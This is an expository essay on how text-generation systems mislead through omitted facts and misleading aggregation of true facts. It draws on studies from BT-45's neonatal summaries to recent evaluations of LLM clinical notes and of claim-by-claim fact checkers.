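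precision = facts that both selected / facts the program selected

recall = facts that both selected / facts the writer selected

Low recall means omissions and low precision means over-inclusion, so this scoring covers two of the errors directly, but it treats all facts as equally important. Suppose the human note contains the warfarin, the fall, the scan and the antibiotic. A program that replaces the warfarin with the sister's insulin scores 3/4 on both measures. A program that replaces the normal scan with the insulin gets the same scores, although a doctor reading its note would still learn about the bleeding risk.

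Duboue and McKeown collected fact sheets on about 1,100 celebrities and paired them with biographies from other websites. Nobody had marked which facts the biographers used, so the program had to infer this. Names and dates were easy to detect because they appear word for word in the text. For other facts, such as occupation, the program grouped people by the value of the fact and compared the wording of their biographies. If biographies of writers used noticeably different word pairs from a random batch of biographies, occupation was probably influencing the text, and the program learned to select it.

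To test the rules, one of the two researchers went through a set of biographies by hand and found that they contained 293 of 1,129 available facts, or 26%. A program that includes everything therefore gets perfect recall and 26% precision. The best learned rules kept 94% of the facts the biographers had used while discarding about half the data. Duboue and McKeown cared more about recall than precision because later steps could remove surplus facts. That preference was sensible for a system with later steps, but it is harder to justify when one model chooses the facts and writes the text in a single pass.

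Barzilay and Lapata (2005), in *Collective Content Selection for Concept-To-Text Generation*, objected to judging each fact alone. Their football program gave every database entry an include score and an omit score, gave every link between related entries a weight, and looked for the selection with the lowest cost:

cost = omit scores of all selected entries + include scores of all omitted entries + weights of all links between a selected and an omitted entry

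In an invented example, one quarterback has an include score of 1.5 and an omit score of 0.5, and another has 0.9 and 1.1. Without links, mentioning only the first has the lowest penalty, 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, compared with 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6 for mentioning both. A link between them with a weight of 0.4 raises the penalty for mentioning only the first to 1.8, so the program mentions both.

The data came from 468 games, 68 of which were used for testing, and the reports were mostly by Associated Press journalists. The journalists used only about 7% of the database entries. Adding links between entries raised the classifier's F-score from 49.75% to 60.15%, its recall from 62% to 77% and its precision from 45% to 53%. The links are the closest this line of work came to handling continuity, because they penalize selecting one linked entry without the other.

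The answers still came from one journalist's report of each game. A program lost points for including a fumble that this journalist left out, even if another journalist would have mentioned it. Whether that matters depends on whether matching a human writer's choices makes a text more useful. Football reports can't be used to test this because readers don't have to act on them.

### Thirty-five nurses and doctors

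The Babytalk team built systems for readers who had to act on what they read. Its first system, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of data on a baby in intensive care, combining sensor readings taken every second with events such as drug doses. It chose what to mention mainly by using rules about medical importance. The team tested BT-45 by asking medical staff what they would do for the baby, as Reiter, Gatt and colleagues describe in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*.

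Clinicians working with the team chose 24 stretches of real data as scenarios and listed 18 possible actions. For each scenario, they marked every action as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, and named one appropriate action as the main target. In one scenario, the target was to adjust the monitoring equipment. Calming the baby, managing its temperature and analysing a blood sample were also appropriate, two actions were neutral, and the other 12 were inappropriate.

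The 35 participants were junior and senior nurses and junior and senior doctors. Each of them saw eight scenarios as a text by human experts, eight as a BT-45 text and eight as graphs, with some background on each baby, and had three minutes per scenario to tick actions on the list. Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, in *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words*, note that the graphs were similar to those commonly shown on the ward, so they stand for existing practice. The score for one person on one scenario was

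score = share of appropriate actions chosen − share of inappropriate actions chosen

In the monitoring scenario, someone who chose two of the four appropriate actions and three of the 12 inappropriate ones would score 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The mean scores were 0.39 for the human texts, 0.34 for BT-45 and 0.33 for the graphs. The difference between BT-45 and the graphs was not significant. Gatt and Portet (2009), in *Text content and task performance in the evaluation of a Natural Language Generation system*, give 0.45, 0.41 and 0.40 for the same experiment. The order is the same, but neither paper explains why the scores differ. In Gatt and Portet's analysis, the human texts scored significantly higher than each of the other formats at the 5% level, but the overall comparison of the three fell just short of it (p = 0.06). The human advantage was therefore probably real but modest, and even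 the human texts averaged well below the maximum of 1.

### Where the computer texts failed

The averages hide a large difference between scenarios:

| Main target action | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust CPAP (breathing support) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove the breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |
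| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |

BT-45 did about as well as the human writers on the first five actions but much worse on the last three. The team reexamined the texts to find out why.

BT-45's rules gave a low rank to readings from faulty sensors. That is usually right, because someone deciding on treatment doesn't need to hear about a loose probe. But when the probe was the problem, the program left out what staff needed to know. In the monitoring scenario, the human text reported a blood oxygen reading that jumped to an implausible 19.2, along with several false readings in another channel. BT-45's text for the same period mentioned a single oxygen spike and no sensor faults. To avoid this error, the program would first have had to determine whether staff should treat the baby or fix the sensor. The team wasn't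 sure that such a diagnosis was feasible, or even desirable.

The temperature scenarios went badly for a different reason. Each baby had one temperature sensor on the chest and one on a toe, and clinicians read the two together. One human text has "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down", where T2 is the toe temperature. BT-45 gave the two starting values in separate sentences and the fall in T2 in a later paragraph. The information was much the same, but the reader had to combine the readings. Across all 24 scenarios, BT-45 produced 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with three in the human texts.

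When the right decision was to do nothing, staff needed an overview, and BT-45 was poor at giving one. It listed small changes without conveying that the baby was generally fine. A nurse who reads a list of changes will reasonably look for something to do about them.

Staff also complained repeatedly, unprompted, about continuity. One BT-45 text reported that blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later, that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Both statements were true, but they made no sense together because the program had left out a jump in the reading to about 19 in between, which it had correctly identified as a sensor artefact.

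The human texts also had breaks like this. In one, the toe temperature falls to 35.4 and later falls to 35.7, and none of the participants objected. The team suspected that readers mind more when the two statements are close together in the text and in time. A checker that flagged every such break would flag texts that readers find clear.

The last failure concerned times. BT-45 grouped repeated attempts to insert a line into a vein as one event and gave the time of the first attempt. This was acceptable when all three attempts failed. But if the third attempt, at 14:08, had succeeded, the program would have reported a successful insertion after three attempts "at 13.53", and readers would have thought the success came 15 minutes earlier than it did.

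Several of these faults go beyond content selection. Describing the temperatures separately is a structuring problem, and the misleading time comes from how the program worded a long event. Reiter and colleagues didn't separate linguistic problems from reasoning problems because they found the division difficult and somewhat artificial. They thought most of the faults arose because BT-45 couldn't tell a story. Pronouns, varied wording and joining sentences were not among the major problems. This finding comes from one system with a very plain style, but it suggests that developers who want to help people make decisions should look first at the choice and arrangement of facts.

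### Similar content, different usefulness

Since the human texts worked better, one possible way to evaluate a program's text is to score how closely its content matches the human version. Reiter and colleagues tried this by marking the events mentioned in each pair of texts and measuring the overlap with the MASI coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The average was 0.21, which they considered low.

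The overlap is slightly higher than the score suggests. Under its usual definition, MASI divides the number of shared events by the number of events in either text, then multiplies the result by a third if each text has something the other lacks. Two texts can therefore share most of their events and still score below 0.33. More importantly, overlap did not correlate significantly with the gap in decision scores. BT-45 texts that shared more events with the human texts were not reliably closer to them in usefulness.

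Gatt and Portet looked for a better measure. They counted the words, events and relevant events in each text. An event was relevant if it concerned a body system that one of the appropriate actions would affect, and they weighted the relevance count by how common each action was. Relevance had almost no relationship with decision scores. Unexpectedly, the more words or events a BT-45 text contained, the worse the decisions were (a correlation of −0.47 in both cases). Over-inclusion could explain this, but longer texts may just have described babies whose cases were harder.

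With only 24 scenarios, a correlation must be above about 0.4 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The result is still a reason to be wary of scoring texts by their similarity to a reference. It doesn't mean that content is unimportant, because if the team was right about the faulty sensors, leaving out one kind of fact cut the staff's score by more than half. An overlap measure gives that fact the same weight as any other event on the list.

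The human reference may also be flawed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the collection for which they break discrepancies down by type, missing facts were the most common. Their standard was strict, since a good short note can leave out things that came up in the conversation. But an evaluator who treats such notes as complete will mark a program down for including something the clinician forgot.

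### Omissions in medical summaries

Language models have no list of importance rules that people can inspect. Clinicians who read their summaries still find the familiar problem of omitted information, and they find it more often than invented information.

In an early count, Francesco Moramarco and colleagues (2022) tested BART, a neural model that predates ChatGPT, on mock consultations with family doctors. Its notes averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions, while notes by human clinicians averaged one error and four omissions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-4 on the same collection of consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They worked at Tortus AI, which sells software for writing clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes, and recruited 50 doctors to review them.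 Two clinicians checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
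| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of errors | 44% | 16.7% |

The two percentages in the second row have different denominators, so it would be a mistake to conclude that omissions were a little over twice as common. By count, there were nine times as many. Asgari and colleagues point out that a hallucination was much more likely to be major, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error picked at random. In total, though, the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. (A fact that takes a patient three sentences to explain may count as three omissions, which would shrink the gap somewhat.)

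In one of their experiments, GPT-4 imitated the old pipeline by first extracting a list of facts from the transcript and then writing the note from the list. Over the 25 notes, this produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 for a single structured prompt. So splitting the work into stages does not guarantee better selection, at least with a 2023 model and that prompt.

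Explicit instructions about content worked much better. In another series, the company's staff added rules such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies, listing each medicine with its dose, and including important negative findings. They also fixed the headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to none. These are hand-written content selection rules like those developers used to put into code, but in English. The result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the company tuned its prompts on the same 25 consultations it used to evaluate them.

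In newer counts, omissions are also more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites a study of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, in which 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital summaries and 11 physicians decided whether to use them. The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

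The physicians in the Stanford pilot rated 88% of the drafts as having no potential for harm, so most of the omissions were probably minor. Some drafts lacked plans for stable long-term conditions. Others didn't convey how uncertain a diagnosis was, or mentioned a detail without giving it enough emphasis, which is an error of misjudged importance rather than omission. These physicians could notice what was missing because they were responsible for the patients, but a doctor who first learns about a patient from the summary wouldn't have the knowledge to do so.

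Omissions look more dangerous when a model gives advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for help. Physicians had already rated 4,249 possible actions, including how much harm would come from taking a wrong one or omitting a right one. Failures to recommend something accounted for 76.6% of the models' severely harmful errors. Choosing actions at random would have produced 63.9%, so the cases themselves explain only part of the imbalance. The task differs from summarising because the model has to come up with a necessary test, not just find it in a record. The selection error is similar, though, since a reply can contain only good advice and still leave out a test the patient urgently needs.

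### Finding what isn't there

One way to look for omissions at scale is to have a second model compare each summary with its source and report anything missing. Fox and colleagues at the company Composo built 500 pairs of clinical notes to test how well this works. In each pair, one note was clean and the other had a fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge model scored the flawed note lower than the clean one, where guessing would get 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for removed ones. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several judgements didn't fix the weakness on omissions.

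They suspected that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, so they had a model list the facts that the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note. The checker therefore does its own content selection, listing what the note should contain before looking at what it does contain. This helped, but most notes with omissions still went undetected. One version caught 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

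OmitEHR, a system from Stanford, brings back the yes-or-no question that Duboue and McKeown asked about celebrities. Hospital doctors have been writing summaries for decades, and each summary is a record of what somebody thought worth including. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes, and had a language model label whether the doctor's summary reflected each sentence. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new patient, this model ranks every sentence in the notes, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top ones:

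candidate omissions = the K highest-ranked sentences that the summary doesn't cover

The experiments used K = 100. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each of 25 patients without knowing which system had produced them. OmitEHR had 141 of its 250 candidates confirmed as meaningful omissions by at least one clinician, compared with 83 for a system that used a language model to judge importance.

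This seems a better use of human texts than scoring by similarity, because the old summaries only point to possible omissions and a clinician decides whether each one matters. However, OmitEHR learns doctors' habits, good and bad. It should flag Mrs Lee's missing warfarin if their summaries usually mention blood thinners after a fall, but it will also miss important details that they routinely leave out.

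### Dropped qualifiers and missing context

Omission is hard to distinguish from falsehood only when a text leaves out part of a sentence, which can broaden the claim. Leaving out the whole sentence just removes information. For example, if a trial found that a drug helped patients under 60 and a summary reports only that it helped patients, the content selection error has produced an unsupported claim.

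Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if, for example, it turned a result about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, or changed "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective". Most models did this even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for model summaries than for human ones in a direct comparison. A change of tense is a mild fault in many contexts, so the higher percentages probably include many harmless cases. Leaving out "under 60" is more serious, because it could mislead a 75-year-old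 reader.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current events. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and insufficient context at 14%. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, which is a reason for some caution about the totals. Context is also the hardest of the three to judge, because a reviewer can check a quotation against its source but has to decide how much background an ordinary reader needs. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but this was one of the few large tests to count missing context at all.

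### Whether importance has a right answer

All of these counts assume that somebody can say what a text should contain. But importance may depend on the reader, so people may disagree about whether leaving out a detail is an error. Some evidence supports this. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without guidance, agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Gatt and Portet found that the link between content and decisions came mainly from the senior doctors.

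Much of this disagreement seems to come from asking a vague question. After Fox and colleagues wrote down what makes a missing fact critical, agreement between models rose to 0.662. They had also changed the models and the items, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. But an independent clinician who used the same rubric on 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and was one grade away on the other three. In Wu and colleagues' test, specialists' ratings were close together for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate. That figure excludes the uncertain actions, where we would expect ratings to differ. Experts seem to agree on the facts and actions that matter most and least, and to disagree on those in between.

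Evaluators can still score content selection when people disagree about which facts to include. Pyramid scoring, for example, gives a fact more weight if more human writers included it. The BT-45 experiment avoided most of the disagreement by having clinicians agree, before anyone read a text, on what staff should do for each baby. The clinicians never had to decide whether each oxygen spike deserved a mention. This approach requires a reader with a definite decision to make, so it works for a nurse beside an incubator but much less well for someone who asks a chatbot about the Eiffel Tower.

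The objection mostly doesn't apply to breaks in continuity. People may disagree about whether a false oxygen reading belongs in the summary, but they don't need to agree on what is important, or even see the baby's data, to know that a value can't decrease from 8.1 to 9.3.

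## Aggregation errors: true facts joined into a misleading sentence

A program that writes one sentence per database entry repeats itself a lot, and developers added aggregation to fix this. *Using Aggregation Makes Generated Text More Comprehensive*, a short account of Hercules Dalianis's doctoral work, describes it as removing redundancy "without losing any information". In its example, four people each own a bicycle, and instead of four sentences, the program writes that "John and Lisa have red bicycles" and that Tom's and Mary's are "blue and yellow respectively".

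That definition covers only missing information, but in most aggregation errors the joined sentence leads readers to believe something they wouldn't have inferred from the separate sentences.

Researchers never agreed on what aggregation is. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in Natural Language Generation*, rejects the definition based on redundancy and sees aggregation as a by-product of careful sentence planning. Mike Reape and Chris Mellish (1999) defined it broadly, as combining two or more linguistic structures into one. According to Theune, Hielkema and Hendriks, in *Performing aggregation and ellipsis using discourse structures*, they distinguished conceptual, discourse, syntactic, semantic, lexical and referential aggregation. Looking at what a program does to the sentences is more useful for finding errors than these definitions are.

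### Joining, embedding and leaving out

Coordination joins parts of equal rank, usually with "and". Shaw (1998), in *Segregatory Coordination and Ellipsis in Text Generation*, points out that "and" has several uses. "John likes Mary and Nancy" means the same as two separate sentences, but "Mary and Nancy are sisters" doesn't, because it means they are each other's sisters. In a sentence about a train that whistled and departed, "and" means "and then".

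Shaw's program, CASPER, was meant to use "and" only where the result could be split cleanly into separate sentences, but readers can mistake this use of "and" for another. Horacek (2013), in *Linguistic aggregation*, warns against merging two sentences about John and Liz each going to a party, because "John and Liz go to a party" suggests that they went together. A program could produce a more dangerous example from Mrs Lee's record: "Mrs Lee and her sister take warfarin and insulin." The women take the two drugs between them, but many readers will think that each woman takes both.

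Embedding turns one fact into a modifier of another. Shaw, in *Clause Aggregation Using Linguistic Knowledge*, packs seven facts about a Ms Jones into one sentence, which calls her a "hypertensive diabetic female patient of Doctor Smith undergoing CABG" (a heart bypass). Grammatically, the doctor could be the one having the operation, though few people would read it that way. The risk is greater when the modifier looks like an explanation:

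> Mrs Lee, who has a chest infection, fell on Monday.

Infections can cause falls in older people, so a doctor may well conclude that this infection caused the fall. The infection appears in the record only as the reason for Wednesday's antibiotic.

Ellipsis depends on readers putting the missing words back correctly. CASPER marks repeated words, then deletes the later copy if they are at the front or in the middle of a clause, and the earlier copy if they are at the end. "On Monday, Al re-stocked coffee and removed rotten milk" therefore omits "on Monday" and "Al" from its second half. The rule is safe as long as the deleted words were the same. But a program that doesn't check this could produce the same pattern from facts with different dates: "On Monday Mrs Lee fell and had a normal head scan." If the scan took place on Tuesday, readers will wrongly assume it was on Monday. The difference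 would matter to a doctor, because a bleed can take time to show up.

Sometimes it is unclear which words are missing. Theune and colleagues built the Virtual Storyteller, which writes fairy tales in Dutch, and wanted it to produce sentences like "Diana gave Brutus a kick and the prince a kiss". They meant that Diana kissed the prince, but the sentence could also mean that the prince kissed Brutus.

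Connectives such as "because", "then" and "but" express how two facts are related. In older systems, the document planner could label each pair of facts with a relation such as "cause" or "contrast", so the program could choose a connective safely. Donia Scott and Clarisse de Souza proposed in 1990 that a program should embed a fact only if it elaborates on another, and should use "and" only for sequences and lists. The storyteller used such labels to choose how to join sentences. A language model that writes the text in one pass has no such label for a developer to inspect.

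Writing only short, separate sentences would avoid most of these errors, but doctors don't write that way. Shaw split the 121 opening sentences of 54 patients' discharge summaries into single facts and found 418, an average of about 3.5 per sentence, with 12 in one sentence.

### Max fell. John pushed him.

Two true facts can create a false impression even when they are in separate sentences. *Preventing False Temporal Implicatures* (Oberlander and Lascarides, 1992) gives the example "Max fell. John pushed him." Most people conclude that the push caused the fall. If Max was already on the ground when John pushed him, both sentences are true, but the reader is wrong about what happened.

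They explain the reading with default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. One is that events normally happened in the order the text mentions them. Another is that when a text mentions a fall and a push, the push normally caused the fall. The second rule is more specific, so it overrides the first, and readers infer that the push happened before the fall even though the text mentions it second.

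To prevent such errors, Oberlander and Lascarides used a method from Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, in *Preventing False Inferences* (1984). The program drafts a sentence, works out what the reader will infer from it, and compares the result with what it knows. If the reader would infer something false, the program rewrites the draft. A text passes if it meets three conditions:

- It is coherent, meaning that the reader can infer some connection between the events.
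- It is reliable, meaning that the connection really holds.
- It is precise, meaning that the reader can tell which connection it is.

If John pushed Max after Max fell, "Max fell. And then John pushed him" gives the right order of events. Using "So" instead could mislead readers, because "Max fell. So John pushed him" could mean that we infer the push from the fall.

Suppose Jim bumps into Mike, they fight, and Mike stabs Jim to death. Telling this in the order it happened leaves the most important event until last. A report that opens with Jim's death and then explains it is clearer, although it relies on the reader to work out the sequence.

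The method's main weakness is that the program needs correct information about what the reader knows. Oberlander and Lascarides considered having it assume ignorance whenever this was uncertain, and showed that this isn't safe. A program that assumes its reader knows nothing about pushes and falls will write "Max fell. John pushed him" to mean that the push came second, and will mislead every reader who knows that pushes cause falls. The note that joined Mrs Lee's fall to her antibiotic has the same problem. A doctor, who knows that antibiotics treat infected cuts, may draw the false conclusion, but someone who doesn't know what antibiotics are for will not. Oberlander and Lascarides worked from invented examples and did not test their rules on readers.

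Saving words can also change the apparent order of events. CASPER sorts facts to put similar ones next to each other, which lets it cut more words. In Shaw's supermarket example, the data list milk, then coffee and tea, but the finished sentence puts milk last because coffee and tea share an aisle. The order doesn't matter in a stock report, but in a medical note without dates, readers could take it for the order of events.

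### Testing aggregation on students

A program can also separate facts that belong together, as BT-45, the intensive-care program, did with two temperatures. In *Aggregation improves learning*, Di Eugenio, Fossati and colleagues (2005) tested whether better grouping of facts helps people learn. Their tutoring system taught students to find faults in a simulated home heating system. A student could ask about a gauge reading and get a hint about which parts might be faulty.

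The original system stated that the oil nozzle "always produces this abnormality when it fails", then repeated the sentence with small changes for six other parts. A second version grouped the parts by the module that contained them and by how likely they were to cause the symptom. The third version grouped them by what they do, as human tutors had done in 23 recorded sessions. Its whole answer was that the combustion was abnormal and that the student should "check the units along the path of the oil and the burner motor".

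This functional grouping had a safeguard against claiming too much. For example, the system's category "electrical devices" contained four parts. If only one was under suspicion, the program named that part. If two or three were, it wrote "some of the electrical devices". It used the category name alone only if all four were under suspicion.

Seventy-five science and engineering students took part, 25 with each version. They all solved the same three problems and then took a test on the heating system.

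| | Original list | Grouped by module and likelihood | Grouped by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Precision in recalling which parts they had replaced | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Average time reading a hint about a gauge | 8 seconds | 14 seconds | 2 seconds |

Students who got the functional version learned more, scoring significantly higher on the test. Tidying the sentences alone had no such benefit. The functional group did not solve the problems faster, though, and replaced slightly more parts than the group with the original list.

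Aggregation may not account for all of the benefit. Di Eugenio and colleagues note that the functional version also gave students more direct instructions about what to do next, and referred to the combustion itself instead of the gauge that measured it. It also left out the parts that were unlikely to be at fault, which is content selection. The experiment is good evidence that the combined changes worked, but it can't isolate the effect of grouping.

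### Fifteen points for the other team

Neural systems make joining errors too. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, examined computer-written reports of basketball games. One report, on a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns, contains this passage:

> Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 points

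Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the Suns. "Added" implies a total to add to, and the only one it could refer to here is the Grizzlies'. Thomson and colleagues call this a context error, a word or phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion because of what surrounds it. They classify it separately from wrong names, numbers and words. The same passage also has an ordinary error, since the Grizzlies' leading scorer was Mike Conley, with 24 points, not Gasol.

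A checker that splits the passage into atomic claims will catch the mistake about Gasol. From the next sentence, it will probably extract "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points", match it to the statistics, and pass it. It misses the error because splitting separates the claim from the preceding mention of the Grizzlies. SAFE, which rewrites each claim to make sense alone, would catch the error if its model wrote "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points for the Grizzlies", but nothing in the sentence requires the model to add the team.

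### One biography, several people

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found a way to make language models produce such errors regularly. They took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by at least two people (4.6 on average), and asked five models to write a biography for each name. The models had to work from five retrieved passages, which could be about different people.

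Given the name Dick Hanley, Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote a biography of a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer of that name and the death date to an American football figure. The biography scores 100% on FActScore, which measures claim precision, because Wikipedia supports every claim in it, although the man it describes never existed. Citations don't solve the problem, because each sentence can cite the correct page for its own fact.

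Chiang and Lee's correction, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the check:

1. Group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the one real person who best fits each group.

The checker then tests every claim in a group against that person's page only:

D-FActScore = claims supported by the page matched to their group / all claims

Suppose a biography contains seven claims, five true of one John Hemming and two true only of other men with that name. FActScore gives it 7/7, or 100%. If the reader can't tell that the claims describe more than one man, D-FActScore gives it 5/7, or about 71%. D-FActScore doesn't penalize a biography for covering two people if it clearly separates them.

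When human annotators applied both measures, D-FActScore came out 8% to 16% lower for the models that mixed people up. Four open models did this often, while ChatGPT did much better. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones, but the flaw in the scoring method doesn't depend on the model.

This could also count as a naming error, since calling one man "the swimmer" would have distinguished the two Hanleys. But each claim is true on its own, and the error appears only when they share a paragraph.

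### Reordering a story

Researchers who study summaries had a name for bad joins, "discourse link error", before claim-splitting became popular. The term appears in FRANK, a typology of factual errors in news summaries that Artidoro Pagnoni, Vidhisha Balachandran and Yulia Tsvetkov published in 2021, and it covers statements connected by the wrong order or the wrong cause. In one example, scientists run successful human trials of a vaccine and then sequence the virus's DNA. FRANK's annotators could see the connection between the statements, but FActScore, published two years later, checked each statement alone.

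*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measured how much this matters. Its benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 items built from television transcripts and books, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story from the shuffled list. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, Amy goes out with John first, and this seems to provoke Mike's violence.

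The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that have swapped order:

shuffle degree = swapped pairs / (n(n − 1)/2), where n is the number of events

Ten events form 45 pairs. The "easy" stories have a shuffle degree of 0.80 to 0.90, or 36 to 40 swapped pairs. The "extreme" stories have a shuffle degree of 0.05 to 0.15, or three to six swapped pairs, and are the hardest to detect. Annotators checked 200 shuffled stories and found that nearly all read smoothly and kept the original events but changed the meaning.

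Zheng and colleagues then had existing detectors score the accurate and shuffled versions against the source. The results below give the chance that a detector scores a random accurate summary above a random shuffled one, so guessing gets 50%.

| Detector | Easy | Extreme | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, reading the whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
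| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| ROUGE-L, word overlap | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

The most informative comparison is between the two uses of GPT-4o mini. The model did somewhat better than chance when it read the whole text, but no better than chance when it checked the same texts claim by claim. All the models tested are now old or small, and a stronger one would probably do much better at reading the whole text. It wouldn't help much with checking claim by claim, because a list of separate claims doesn't contain the order of events.

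Zheng and colleagues also built a detector, DoveScore, that checks the order of events as well as the individual facts. It beat the existing claim-by-claim and sentence-by-sentence methods by more than 8%.

Some MontageLie stories may state a false order outright, instead of just implying one as the benchmark's description suggests, because the instructions told GPT-4o mini that each new event happened after everything already in the story. The benchmark measures how well detectors find deliberate shuffling. It doesn't measure how often a model gets the order wrong when it is asked for an accurate summary.

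### Whose mistake is it?

It would be unreasonable to blame a writer for every false conclusion that readers draw. Joshi and colleagues faced this problem in 1984, when they wanted question-answering programs to avoid misleading people. They extended the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. Their version adds that if a true answer might imply something the speaker believes to be false, the speaker should say more to prevent that inference. Suppose most associate professors have tenure but Sam doesn't. If someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor, a good answer is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure".

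Joshi and colleagues limited this duty. A program has to block a false conclusion only if it can detect the falsehood from the information it is already using to answer the question. It doesn't have to search all its stored information for possible misunderstandings.

The limit gives sensible results for the examples so far. The reason for Mrs Lee's antibiotic is in the same entry of the record as the antibiotic, so a program that lets readers connect it to the fall has made an error. Thomas's team was likewise in the game's statistics along with his points. By contrast, a doctor who reads that Mrs Lee takes warfarin might assume that she has an irregular heartbeat, a common reason for prescribing it. If she takes it for a clot in her leg, the mistake is the doctor's, because the record gives no reason for the drug and the program had nothing to check.

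The limit is much looser for a language model. Joshi and colleagues wanted to keep the program's reasoning manageable, and they could assume that the program was working with a small part of its knowledge. A model with a patient's whole record in its prompt is arguably working with all of it, so missing a conflict is harder to excuse.

A writer who had the information to prevent a misreading isn't always at fault, because a few readers will misunderstand almost anything. Oberlander and Lascarides imagine someone who believes that greeting people makes them stand up, and who therefore reads "Max stood up. John greeted him" as saying that the greeting came first. A writer who knows this can add "then", but nobody would call the original wording faulty. It seems fair to blame the writer when the source contradicts the conclusion and a substantial share of the intended readers would draw it.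 Evaluators could measure that share by asking several readers what they took the text to mean. This would take more work than asking one annotator to mark errors, but it would depend less on that annotator's ability to imagine misreadings.

### Hallucination or a separate category

Under Reiter's broad definition, the Thomas sentence is a hallucination. The strongest argument for counting it as one is its effect on users. A doctor who thinks that Mrs Lee cut herself has been misled, even though every word in the note was accurate. A company that excluded such sentences from its hallucination rate would give customers too low a figure.

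Developers have good reason to separate wrong numbers from misleading joins, because the two faults need different repairs. A wrong number means that the program misread or invented something, while a misleading join means that it combined correct facts badly.

Reiter, Thomson and Sundararajan include context errors in the overall count of accuracy errors but label them separately. That seems the better practice, because a combined total alone can hide a change in the kind of error. If a new model makes ten fewer number errors per hundred reports but ten more misleading joins, its total stays the same, while its score on a claim-by-claim benchmark goes up.

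## Referring-expression errors: readers who cannot tell which thing is meant

A sentence can state a fact correctly and still mislead readers if they attach it to the wrong person or thing. In the text about Mrs Lee's household, for example, readers could mistake who "she" is in the statement that she takes insulin.

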